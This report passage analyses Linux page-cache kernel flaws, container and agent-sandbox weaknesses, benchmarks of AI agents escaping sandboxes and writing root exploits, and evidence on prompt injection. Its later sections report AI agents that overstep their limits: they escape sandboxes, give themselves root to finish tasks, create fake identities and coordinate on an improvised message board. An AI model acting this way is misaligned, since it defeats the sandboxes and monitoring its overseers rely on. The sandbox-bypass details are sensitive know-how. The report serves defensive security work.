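Researchers at the security company Theori found Copy Fail with the help of an AI tool. One short script gave them root on Ubuntu 24.04, Amazon Linux 2023, Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10.1 and SUSE 16. Earlier flaws of this sort were less dependable. Dirty Cow, from 2016, often took several attempts and sometimes crashed the machine. The University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) gives Linux 4.14 as the first affected version. Help Net Security's *Fragnesia* (2026) reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency,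 soon added Copy Fail to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.

Dirty Frag, which followed a week later, consists of two flaws that also change cached pages but reach them through the kernel's networking code. InfoQ's *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag* explains that the researcher Hyunwoo Kim combined them because each works on systems where the other may not.

| Flaw | Made public | Part of the kernel | What an ordinary account needs |
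|---|---|---|---|
| Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) | 29 April 2026 | Interface to the encryption code | The interface, which nearly all distributions enable by default |
| Dirty Frag, first flaw (CVE-2026-43284) | 7 May 2026 | IPsec, which encrypts network traffic | Permission to create a namespace, which Ubuntu sometimes refuses |
| Dirty Frag, second flaw (CVE-2026-43500) | 7 May 2026 | RxRPC, a network protocol | The RxRPC module, which most distributions leave out but Ubuntu loads by default |

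Disabling the module behind Copy Fail didn't protect against Dirty Frag. A patch for Dirty Frag then accidentally activated another flaw, Fragnesia, according to Kim. In June the security company JFrog published its research on DirtyClone. *DirtyClone Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability fixes available* (Stanescu, 2026) places that flaw in the same components. Someone choosing a boundary for an agent should therefore expect more flaws of this type, even on a machine with all the known ones patched.

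### Whether containers keep their files separate

People disagreed about whether a program could use these flaws to escape a container. Xint's *Copy Fail*, the discoverers' summary, warns that it could take over the whole machine, because all containers on a host share its page cache. *Mitigation strategy for copy.fail and disk cache poisoning of setuid binaries* (2026), a blog post from the following week, replies that this isn't generally true. Containers often have their own copies of the files they need, so an attacker who alters a program in the container doesn't change the host's copy, and still has to get someone outside the container to run the altered one. The post also assumes that root in the container corresponds to an unprivileged account on the host. It says containers are safe as long as the host shares no files with them and never runs files from them.

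Both sides accept that processes reading the same file share its cached pages, but they disagree about how often containers really have separate files. Im's second *Copy Fail* article (2026) points out that container images consist of layers, and that container software stores identical layers only once. Two containers built on the same Debian layer appear to have private copies of its files, but both read the same files on the host. If one container writes to a file normally, the system first makes a private copy for it. Copy Fail bypasses the normal write process, so the system makes no copy and the other container sees the change.

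Another analysis, *copy.fail*, reaches the same conclusion about shared layers. Docker (2026) agrees and adds that the host also reads the altered pages if it uses the same file. Im reports reaching root on the host from an unprivileged container through a program file belonging to the container software. The software makes this file available read-only inside every container to save memory, so a developer may be sharing a file with the container without having chosen to. The assumption about root is also too broad. It holds for rootless containers, but Docker's normal setup on Linux doesn't map container root to an unprivileged account.

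The evidence favours Im on the facts, but the blog post's condition is still a valid test. A container cannot affect the host by altering cached files if the two share no files, but it is hard for a developer to confirm that they share none.

Until version 29.4.3, Docker's default settings let containers use the vulnerable encryption interface. Docker first tried to block it with a seccomp filter, which can check only the immediate arguments of a system call. An older networking system call stores its details elsewhere in memory, so the filter couldn't distinguish a request for the encryption interface from an ordinary network request. Version 29.4.2 blocked the older call completely, which broke networking for many 32-bit programs. Version 29.4.3 restored the call and relied instead on AppArmor and SELinux, two kernel components that restrict programs according to written policies and can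 check a request whichever system call makes it. On machines where neither is active, containers can still reach the vulnerable interface through the older call until someone updates the kernel.

### A test with rootless Podman

A May 2026 test of the Copy Fail attack shows both the protection a container offers and its limits. *CVE-2026-31431* (2026), a blog post by an engineer who helps run build machines for the GNOME desktop project, describes running the attack in Podman, a container program that works without a root daemon. The test machine ran Fedora 43 with an unpatched kernel. Podman placed the container in a user namespace that mapped the container's root user to an ordinary account on the host.

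Inside the container, the attack altered the cached copy of a setuid program and made the test user root. On the host, this root user was still the ordinary account that had started the container, with no permission to change system files or control other users' processes. The engineer had turned off the container's seccomp filter to record the attack's system calls, so the filter did not help contain the attack.

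The engineer added a correction the next day. Containers that use the same image layers still share cached pages, so an attacker could alter a program that another container later runs, without becoming root on the host. According to the post, this is harder than the original attack because the attacker has to know which layers the containers share and which programs they will run. The test covered only the simpler attack, so it shows that translated account numbers limit what root in the container can do, but it doesn't show that the container protects files it shares with others.

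GNOME's setup uses a separate account for Podman, but a developer on a laptop would probably start it from their own. Root in the container would then map to the developer's account, so a program that escaped the container could read the developer's keys without root on the host.

### What follows for a sandbox that shows the host's libraries

The published tests covered only containers, so applying their results to a coding agent's OS-level sandbox is an inference. Codex on Linux lets the agent read the host's filesystem, including its library directory, and ai-jail gives read-only access to the host's system directories. Such sandboxes share files with the host by design, which a safe container must avoid, according to the blog post. The agent reads the same C library file, in the same cached pages, that root services load.

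On an unpatched kernel, an agent that could reach one of the flawed interfaces could probably change that library in memory, and root services would then run the changed code. The read-only mount wouldn't stop it, because these flaws require only read permission. With no_new_privs set, the agent couldn't become root by running an altered setuid program itself. But if the agent had altered sudo and the developer later ran it in an ordinary terminal, the altered code would run as root. This kind of sandbox may therefore be more exposed to page-cache flaws than a container with its own image, although both use the host's kernel.

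How exposed a sandbox is depends on its other restrictions. A seccomp filter that blocked access to the encryption interface would stop Copy Fail, and one that prevented the agent from creating namespaces would stop the IPsec part of Dirty Frag. A virtual machine avoids the problem more simply, because it has its own kernel and page cache. Altering a library that many programs use can also crash them, as Im notes.

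These details affect how urgently a developer should treat such flaws. Xint gives them lower priority on single-user laptops than on shared machines, because the only user is already there, but high priority on sandboxes for agents. A laptop with a sandboxed agent fits both descriptions, but it is more like a shared machine because its owner has given the agent fewer rights than the account has. If the agent has no sandbox, the lower ranking is more reasonable.

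### User namespaces help sandboxes and expose more of the kernel

Building a sandbox involves operations that Linux normally reserves for root, such as changing which files a process can see. User namespaces let an ordinary account perform them, but only inside the namespace. Bubblewrap and rootless Podman use these namespaces, so a developer can confine an agent without giving the sandboxing program root privileges.

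The disadvantage is that programs in a user namespace can make requests that the kernel would otherwise accept only from root. Much of the code that handles those requests was written when only administrators could reach it. Canonical, the company that develops Ubuntu, explains that user namespaces can be dangerous even without bugs of their own, because they let ordinary users reach bugs elsewhere. It cites a 2023 Google report in which 44% of exploits depended on user namespaces. Researchers had submitted those exploits to a Google reward programme, so the figure may not match what attackers use.

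The first Dirty Frag flaw requires a capability for administering networks. *Mitigation strategy for copy.fail* treats that as a significant obstacle because ordinary processes don't usually have it. But on most distributions, an ordinary process can create a user namespace and have every capability inside it, according to Qualys' *Three bypasses of Ubuntu's unprivileged user namespace restrictions* (2025). Those capabilities don't apply to the host, but they were enough to reach the flawed code.

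To reduce this risk, Debian and Ubuntu have a setting that turns off user namespaces for all ordinary accounts. Ubuntu's *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction* recommends it only for emergencies, because it stops desktop environments and container programs from working. Since version 24.04, Ubuntu has used a more selective restriction by default. Any program can create a user namespace, but it gets no additional capabilities there unless its AppArmor profile, the policy for that program, allows them.

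In March 2025, Qualys published three ways around this restriction. Ubuntu needs permissive profiles for some of the programs it installs, and each bypass runs the attacker's commands under one of those profiles. Ubuntu doesn't regard the bypasses as vulnerabilities, because they only let a user do what most distributions already allow, and it argues that imperfect protection is better than none. That argument is fair for a program such as a document viewer, which an attacker may be able to hijack without getting it to start a shell, but it is weaker for a coding agent, which needs a shell to do its work.

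A year later, Qualys' *CrackArmor* (2026) described flaws in AppArmor itself that let an ordinary user trick a privileged program into adding, replacing or removing profiles. This gave the user another way around the namespace restriction and could also lead to root. On an Ubuntu server with a particular mail program installed, a new profile prevented sudo from giving up its root rights, and sudo then ran the mail program as root. Kernel developers had tried to eliminate similar failures in Linux 3.1. Qualys also got root on Ubuntu 24.04.3 and Debian 13.1 through memory errors in AppArmor's kernel code. Because the tricked program was setuid, no_new_privs should block these attacks from inside a sandbox.

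Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fragnesia Flaw Hands Linux Local Users Root Access* lists restricting user namespaces as one temporary defence against Fragnesia. Turning them off completely may prevent the agent's sandbox from starting, and running the agent without a sandbox would usually be worse. However, only the program that builds the sandbox needs to create a namespace, and it can then apply a seccomp filter that stops the agent's commands from creating more. The filter would break some tools that the agent uses, including container programs and browsers that build their own sandboxes.

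## How well AI agents find and use privilege-escalation flaws

Bad settings take the least skill for an agent to recognise and exploit, since it often needs only a well-documented command. Adapting a published exploit, a program that takes advantage of a particular kernel flaw, is harder because code written for one version of the kernel may fail or crash on another. To use an unreported flaw, the agent has to find a mistake in millions of lines of code and write the exploit itself. By late 2026 AI agents had done all three, but with very different reliability and cost.

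### Using bad settings

In 2023, Happe, Kaplan and Cito gave language models an ordinary account on Linux machines with planted weaknesses and measured how often the models gained root access. *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* (Probst, Happe and Cito, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo solved 33% of those test cases alone and 67% with hints, while a professional human tester solved 75% alone and 91% with hints. The paper also says the 2023 study found a rate of around 80% for models of this class, but doesn't explain the difference.

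Their own study, from April 2026, used the same 12 test cases but focused on small models that run on a single consumer graphics card. Each case was a separate virtual machine with one weakness. Some had setuid programs or sudo rules that granted too much access, and one had a user in the docker group. Others had weak, reused or carelessly stored passwords, or scheduled jobs that ran as root and used files the user could change. The agent had 40 rounds to issue commands and read the results. A case counted as solved if the agent became root or found root's password in at least one of three runs, so a model could fail two of its three runs and still get credit.

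The researchers also tried several ways to help the models. The most effective was having the model analyse each command's output before choosing the next command. Another was supplying relevant pages from public guides to privilege escalation.

| Model | Alone | With hints | With techniques | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8% | 8% | 17% | 67% |
| Llama3.1 8B | 8% | 17% | 17% | 67% |
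| WhiteRabbitNeo 7B | 8% | 25% | 17% | 42% |
| Llama3.1 70B | 17% | 33% | 25% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8% | 25% | 42% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 67% | Not tested | Not tested |

The models had more trouble finding a weakness than exploiting it. Without hints, none of them searched the user's files for passwords, although human testers do this routinely. In one case, every model listed the exploitable setuid program but then tried others instead. The hints were short and general, such as "there might be some bad sudo binaries". One model misread that hint as a warning not to use sudo. Probst and colleagues point out that free scanning tools produce similar hints, so an agent that ran one wouldn't need hints from a person.

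With both hints and techniques, all five models became root through the docker group and through unrestricted sudo rights. These models are from the 2024 generation, so current models can probably do much better. Training can also make a small model better at this task. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) describes training a model with four billion parameters to become root on Linux.

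### Escaping from containers

Larger models did much better than smaller ones on SandboxEscapeBench, a test by researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes its 18 tasks, in which an agent starts inside a container and has to read a file outside it. The container runs in a virtual machine, so an agent that escapes is still isolated from the researchers' computer. The agent has a shell, usually with root privileges inside the container. The researchers tell it to escape but don't say which weakness they left open.

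Four tasks involve Kubernetes, a system for managing many containers. Eight involve the software that runs containers or its settings, including an exposed Docker socket, and six involve the kernel, including a page-cache flaw. All the weaknesses are documented and have known exploits, so the benchmark measures how well agents exploit bad settings and known flaws, not how well they discover new ones.

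An expert rated each task from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional with experience of container escapes would need to complete it, and two other experts largely agreed with the ratings. Tasks at levels 1 and 2 should take such a professional less than half an hour. Each model made five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt.

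The largest models usually escaped at levels 1 and 2, which included containers with excessive privileges, host folders the container could change, and access to the Docker daemon. At level 3, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts (95% confidence interval 26% to 56%). No model succeeded at level 4 or 5. Across all tasks, GPT-5 escaped in 50% of attempts and Opus 4.5 in 49%, although the paper later gives 56% for Opus. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 escaped in 18%, and GPT-OSS-120B, a model that anyone can download, in 16%.

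Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5.2 escaped in only 27% of attempts, and in 92% of its failures it stopped before using up its tokens. The researchers could not tell whether this came from changes in its training.

The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling of the budget added a similar amount. Many attempts cost only about a dollar, so an attacker who failed could afford to try again. Marchand and colleagues therefore warn against treating a weakness as safe just because no model exploited it within a given budget.

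Within two months of the first results, the researchers tested newer models with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, solved every task at least once in five attempts, including those at levels 4 and 5, so the public version of the benchmark can no longer measure how much better a stronger model is. Opus 4.5 had come out less than five months before Mythos Preview, but some of the gain over it may have come from the token budget, which was 40 times larger.

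Mythos Preview still failed 14 times, and the sandbox had stopped responding in every case, usually because the agent had broken it while trying a destructive exploit. For the other three models in the update, crashes occurred in 47% to 65% of failures. A kernel crash in the benchmark stopped only a virtual machine, but on a Linux laptop it could stop the whole computer. The developer would notice, but might mistake an attempted escape for an ordinary crash.

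Hints about the weakness helped GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 most when the budget was below 100,000 tokens. With larger budgets, hints helped GPT-5 little, but Opus still solved about twice as many of the hard tasks with hints as without. The trouble small models had finding weaknesses may therefore not hold back a stronger model that has enough time to explore.

### Turning known bugs into exploits

Models may do well on documented flaws partly because their training data included exploits for them. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark, gives less of this advantage. It contains 898 real flaws, 193 of them in the Linux kernel. Some of the kernel flaws had published exploits, but many did not. For each flaw, the agent received the source code, a description of the flaw, and an input that triggered it. Triggering a kernel flaw may only crash the machine, so the agent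 had to develop an exploit that ran code with privileges it shouldn't have.

The kernel tasks ran in virtual machines, where an OS-level sandbox called nsjail restricted the agent's process, so they are more relevant to a sandboxed coding agent than tests that start from an unrestricted account. Agents had two hours per task. The researchers first turned off two common protections, one that places the kernel at a random address in memory so that an exploit can't easily predict where its parts are, and one that restricts user namespaces. They then turned both on and repeated the tasks each model had solved.

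| Model | Kernel flaws exploited, protections off | Kernel flaws exploited, protections on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.1 | 0 | 0 |

With the protections on, the best model exploited about 4% of the 193 kernel flaws, far below the results on SandboxEscapeBench. This is partly because kernel exploits are hard to write, since they often depend on exact timing, a memory layout that other processes keep changing, and the kernel's configuration. Some of the flaws may also be impossible to exploit. The time limit mattered too, since Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks across the whole benchmark when the researchers extended the limit to six hours.

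An agent that can exploit only 4% of flaws may still become root on an out-of-date kernel, because the kernel can have many flaws and the agent needs only one that works. An agent with web access may also not have to write the exploit from scratch. UW–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* lists publicly available exploit code for Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and a third flaw from the same spring, Dirty Decrypt. SecurityWeek reports that in July 2026, agents at OpenAI became root by adapting a published exploit for another kernel flaw.

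The benchmark's main count also leaves out many successful attacks, because Wang and colleagues counted only those that used the flaw they had assigned. Across all 898 tasks, GPT-5.5 carried out 210 successful attacks but used the assigned flaw in only 120 of them. The figures for Mythos Preview were 226 and 157. In most of the uncounted attacks, the agent had found an easier flaw near the assigned one. In a few, it decided the assigned flaw was unusable and searched the software for another.

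### Finding new flaws

Mythos Preview also found flaws in software that nobody had prepared for a test. Anthropic reports that it wrote local privilege escalation exploits for Linux and other operating systems without human help. The exploits used race conditions, which are errors that appear only when operations happen in a particular order, and got around the random placement of the kernel in memory. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, found several kernel flaws with the company's ordinary coding agent, the same product that developers run on their laptops. Attackers could exploit these flaws over a network, so they weren't local escalations.

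OpenAI has since searched the kernel on a much larger scale. Its *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November 2026, describes a system of agents that looks for flaws, writes exploits to confirm them, and drafts patches. In mid-October the company ran the system with a model it had not yet released. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits*, the targets ran the latest kernel on an ordinary desktop system from a common distribution, with the distribution's standard protections.

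The first group of agents chose security-relevant parts of the kernel that an ordinary user can reach. According to ENTER.CO's *OpenAI*, they chose 5,034 targets with about 2.8 million lines of code, or 7% of the kernel. A second group read this code and reported 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours.

Other agents then tried to trigger each suspected flaw in an isolated virtual machine. In 30 hours they reproduced 1,724 of them, or 74.7%. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI trova 948 vulnerabilità in Linux con un nuovo modello AI* calls the rest false positives. But TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reports that mistaken analysis accounted for only 3% of the unreproduced cases, so others may be real flaws that the agents failed to trigger.

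The agents judged that 1,238 of the reproduced flaws could give root, by Punto Informatico's count, and wrote 1,169 working root exploits. They also produced 291 demonstrations of information leaks, which can help an attacker locate things in the kernel's memory. Some of the root exploits relied on the same underlying mistake, so OpenAI grouped them, which left 948 distinct flaws, each with a working root exploit and a proposed patch. Human researchers review the exploits and patches before the company sends anything to the kernel's maintainers.

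The run cost $1,213,430 in API credits, or about $1,280 for each flaw. Security contests have paid $20,000 and $70,000 for single exploits of this kind. OpenAI considers its figure an upper limit because it expects better tools to reduce the cost, according to Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026). The figure doesn't include building the system or reviewing its results, so an attacker starting from nothing would have other expenses, but one who wanted only one way to become root could stop at the first success.

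OpenAI's results improved quickly during 2026. In June, The Hacker News (2026) reported that the company's security programme had produced 24 local privilege escalation exploits for Linux, which TechRadar attributes to GPT-5.5-Cyber. A July run with GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166. The October run produced more than five times as many as the July run and cost about 2.4 times as much, even though developers had spent the three months between the two runs strengthening the kernel's code.

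| OpenAI's work | Target | Root exploits | API cost | Cost per exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results reported in June 2026 | Linux kernel | 24 | Not given | Not given |
| July 2026 run | Linux kernel | 166 | $513,690 | About $3,090 |
| October 2026 run | Ordinary desktop system | 948 | $1,213,430 | About $1,280 |
| Hardened-kernel run | Adapted version of Google's kernelCTF | 21 | $32,936 | About $1,570 |

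The last row comes from a separate test on the hardened kernel that Google uses in kernelCTF, a programme that pays researchers for exploits. This kernel has extra protections and less code for an attacker to reach. In a small run of 112 hours, the system produced 21 root exploits and 25 demonstrations of information leaks. By comparison, Google's programme had accepted 26 previously unknown privilege escalation exploits from researchers in 2026. The two OpenAI runs had very different budgets, which makes their totals hard to compare. Hardening probably leaves fewer flaws to find, but the average cost per exploit was only about 23% higher on the hardened kernel.

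In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successful root exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of them used a previously unknown flaw instead of the one assigned. Those 20 exploits worked but did not test the assigned flaws. OpenAI tightened its instructions and added an independent check. SandboxEscapeBench had a similar problem with four unplanned escape routes, two of which used default login details that the researchers had left on the virtual machine. A developer who closes one known route should therefore expect a capable agent to look for others.

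TechRadar suggests that OpenAI's report resembles guerrilla marketing for its next model. The company does benefit from the publicity, but developers outside it were working on many of the same flaws. By the end of the ten-day analysis, maintainers had fixed 61 of the 948 flaws in the main version of Linux and were preparing patches for 43. Another 299 were under public discussion, and the remaining 545 had no public fix or discussion. Infobae describes this as progress the maintainers made on their own. Attackers could therefore also have found some of these flaws without OpenAI's system.

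### What the tests say about ordinary coding sessions

All these researchers told their agents to attack, so the success rates show what an agent could do if something led it to try. They don't predict how often a coding agent will try to become root when a developer asks it to fix a failing test. In the tests of bad settings and container escapes, the researchers planted a weakness in every task, so those rates apply only to machines that have one. SandboxEscapeBench also had almost no monitoring, and its agents had no reason to avoid detection.

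Large budgets matter more for some attacks than for others. Few coding sessions use 100 million tokens, and none resembles a run that costs over a million dollars. But the agents in SandboxEscapeBench exploited common misconfigurations with far smaller budgets, and a single attempt could cost about a dollar. An agent on a laptop with an open Docker socket doesn't need a large budget to exploit it.

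Release safeguards can also limit what agents do. Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments through special access programmes in which OpenAI and Anthropic turn off the filters that normally block requests for help with attacks. When the researchers restored OpenAI's filters for GPT-5.5, they blocked every attempt to write an exploit. The agent couldn't take even one action in 88.2% of cases, and in the rest it never got beyond examining the target.

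This is good evidence that the filters work against an open request for an exploit, but it doesn't show that they would stop every route to root, since the researchers used their standard prompt and didn't try to disguise the task. A filter may also miss attacks that exploit bad settings, because the commands can look like ordinary development work. In SandboxEscapeBench, most models began every task without refusing, although GPT-5.2 refused 4 of the 18 at the start. A model that runs on the developer's own machine may have no filter at all. For their study of small models, Probst and colleagues replaced Llama3.1 8B with a public version altered to remove its refusals.

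In other ways the tests may underestimate what a coding agent can do. Marchand and colleagues gave their agents a simple harness and no search tool, whereas an agent on a laptop can often search the web for a published exploit and install tools to use it. ExploitGym allowed one attempt per task and supplied no specialised security tools. All the benchmarks' privilege escalation tasks used Linux, so their success rates don't apply directly to macOS or Windows, although Anthropic's results show that Linux isn't the only system at risk.

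### OpenAI's warning about unpatched machines

OpenAI concluded from its October run that, for the near and medium term, an ordinary account on a system without the latest patches should be treated as "functionally equivalent to root access for a well-resourced threat actor". If this is right, a developer can't rely on an ordinary account's limited permissions to contain a capable attacker on an out-of-date laptop.

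The run supports the warning. OpenAI's agents attacked the latest kernel, so even a fully updated machine had hundreds of flaws that could give root on the day of the run. The term "well-resourced" makes the warning too narrow, though. Finding new flaws is expensive, but once someone has published an exploit, an attacker with little money can download it.

The time available for updating has also shrunk. In the talk *LLMs and the kernel security process*, Kroah-Hartman, a long-standing member of the Linux kernel's security team, gives the average time before attackers exploit a flaw as 63 days in 2018, 5 days in 2024 and minus 7 days in 2026. The 2026 figure is negative because attacks now begin, on average, before the date from which the time is counted. Meanwhile, the number of flaws disclosed each month across all software rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according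 to Google figures that ENTER.CO cites.

In a July review, *Linux kernel CVEs published since 2026-07-01*, Sultan (2026) sorted all 481 kernel flaws that had entered the public CVE catalogue that month by severity and by how exposed real machines were to them. Sultan concluded that none generally justified patching outside the normal schedule, though a few were urgent for particular set-ups, such as servers that run strangers' virtual machines on certain AMD processors.

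Sultan's conclusion and OpenAI's are partly compatible, because Sultan rated flaws one at a time. Each flaw may be a low priority on a typical laptop, but an attacker with hundreds to choose from still has a good chance of finding one that works. Sultan also wrote before the October run, which showed how cheaply agents can turn many such flaws into exploits. Sultan's review gives developers a reason not to interrupt work for every new kernel flaw, but it doesn't justify leaving a machine unpatched for months or assuming that an ordinary account will stop an agent that is trying to become root.

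OpenAI's comparison with root is less certain for an agent in an OS-level sandbox, because the sandbox can block access to some of the flawed code. The October run measured what an ordinary desktop user could reach, which is usually more than a well-sandboxed process can. Still, the agents in ExploitGym exploited some kernel flaws from inside nsjail, and OpenAI's system found 21 ways to become root on a kernel with much less exposed code. OpenAI recommends keeping software up to date and adding isolation tools such as Firecracker, which runs programs in microVMs, and gVisor, which handles most of a program's system calls outside the host's kernel.

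## What would lead a coding agent to attempt it

No researcher tells an agent on a developer's laptop to attack, so something else has to prompt the attempt. Anthropic distinguishes three sources of danger: a user who gives a harmful or careless instruction, an agent that oversteps to finish its task, and an outsider who steers the agent through something it reads or installs. Most published evidence concerns stolen data and unauthorised commands, and only a little concerns gaining root access.

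### Careless instructions and tired approvals

Deliberate misuse matters least on a personal laptop, where the owner can usually become root without an agent's help, and more on a work laptop where the employer withholds root access. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, includes a test of 61 plainly malicious requests to Claude Code, such as writing malware. The testers made each request ten times, without the extra filters that a released product may have. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the time and the earlier Opus 5 refused 83.6%.

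Carelessness is probably more common. A developer may ask the agent to get around a check that is in the way, or to run a destructive command the developer doesn't understand. If a build keeps failing with a permission error and the developer types "do whatever it takes", the agent could reasonably read this as permission to use sudo or loosen a setting.

Approval prompts are supposed to catch such mistakes, but Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of the prompts. Most of what a coding agent proposes is probably harmless, so this rate doesn't show that users approved harmful commands. Anthropic worries that people pay less attention to each prompt as the number of prompts grows. Experienced users let commands through automatically about twice as often as new users, though they also interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting works only if the user notices the agent's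 mistake, which is harder when its commands are long.

A user can also pass on someone else's harmful instruction without knowing it. In February 2026, during an internal security exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it. The employee ran the prompt, which looked like routine setup work but included a step for Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. When Anthropic ran the same prompt 25 times, Claude completed the theft 24 times.

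The model's defences rely heavily on what the user seems to want, and here the user gave the instruction. Anthropic says that a human contractor would have done the same with that script. The theft needed only the employee's own rights, so the test doesn't show that Claude would have run a kernel exploit if the prompt had included one. But on a laptop with passwordless sudo, a similar prompt could include a step that runs as root and looks just as routine.

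### Agents that overstep to finish a task

Agents sometimes break rules while trying to be helpful. Anthropic has seen Claude models search a project's history for the answers to a coding test and escape a sandbox to complete a task. In its experience, more capable models make fewer obvious errors but are better at finding ways to complete a task that nobody thought to forbid.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which covers a series of break-ins by its agents in 2026, describes a training task in which an agent had to publish a post on a practice website and make it show a particular update time. The site offered no way to set the time, so the agent explored its environment, discovered that its browser had root privileges, used them to give itself root, and changed the time. Nobody had mentioned hacking, but the agent was rewarded in training for getting past the obstacle,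 and a badly configured program gave it a way to do so. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more frequent over one of the model's training runs.

Anthropic has measured a similar tendency in a sandbox it had deliberately weakened. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports results from more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which an agent could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, in 3.1%. Two other recent models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, did so in 3.3% and 5.1%.

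That is a large improvement, but Mythos 5.2 also wrote more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic acknowledges makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The scenarios also gave the agent an unusually strong reason to escape, so even the 39% rate is weak evidence of how often an agent would do so while fixing a failing test.

Rates in real work are much lower. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases of the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, and very rare cases of it starting helper agents with those checks turned off. These made up less than 0.01% of the monitored completions, and in all of them the model was trying to finish the user's task. A completion is a single model reply. A busy agent may produce thousands a month, so a rate just under 0.01% could still mean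 several cases a year for one developer.

In a more serious overstep, Mythos 5 created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub during a July 2026 evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, according to Arghire (2026) in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*.

SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company's Own Systems* describes the clearest case of privilege escalation. On 19 July 2026, agents in an evaluation used a published kernel flaw to gain root access on the machine running their container. The evaluation differed from ordinary coding in ways that made an attack more likely. It tested hacking ability, so the agents' task was to write exploits, and OpenAI had turned off the filters that its products use against such requests. OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow. The model behind most of that month's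 break-ins was a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and didn't intend to release.

Many of the tasks may also have been impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised to help one another. Agents became more likely to take part the longer they worked. A sandbox on a laptop can create a milder version of this situation if it blocks something the task needs, because the agent then has a reason to look for a way around the restriction.

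OpenAI's preliminary experiments suggest that the instructions and harness of its Codex product could reduce a model's tendency to attack systems outside the task to less than 1% of its level under the plain instructions used for research models. Codex also has a second model that reviews risky actions, which would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the runs that OpenAI checked. A developer who uses the same model in a minimal harness gets neither protection. Most laptops also have no security team, whereas OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on the day its agents became root.

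### How often prompt injection works

An outsider who hijacks an agent gets whatever access the developer has given it. *Your AI, My Shell* (2025), a study of AI code editors, calls the hijacked AI the "attacker's shell".

Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5 to 6% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt each one to earlier results. These figures come from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions in attacking AI models. Newer models have been tested on a different Gray Swan benchmark, whose September 2026 version had 1,804 attacks that the company chose because they worked on several models.

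| Model | Version of the benchmark | One attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | September 2026 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | September 2026 | Not given | Not given | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 0.2% | Not given | 2.0% |
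| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Not given | Not given | 20.0% |

Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 involved agents that operate a graphical screen. In coding scenarios, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 0.3% of the time, though in about half of the coding runs an older model, Opus 4.8, took over after a safety filter was triggered. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant model from another company, and most of the others Anthropic lists had rates between 24% and 53%. Success rates therefore depend heavily on the model, at least for this set of attacks.

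The July rows come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). Between July and September, the measured rate for Opus 5 within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%. By September, the testers had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the reported results and had begun to include the switch to an older model. Such a rate measures how a model performs against a particular set of attacks, and an attacker on the internet can write new ones.

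Products add further checks. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded across 129 scenarios when Opus 5 ran as a browser agent in Anthropic's own software. This is encouraging, but a test of that size could also show no successes if the true success rate were 1 or 2%. OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

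### Two demonstrations on coding agents

Benchmarks report averages over many attacks. NVIDIA and the AI Now Institute each built one realistic trap, and these examples show more clearly how an ordinary request can end with a stranger's code running on the developer's machine.

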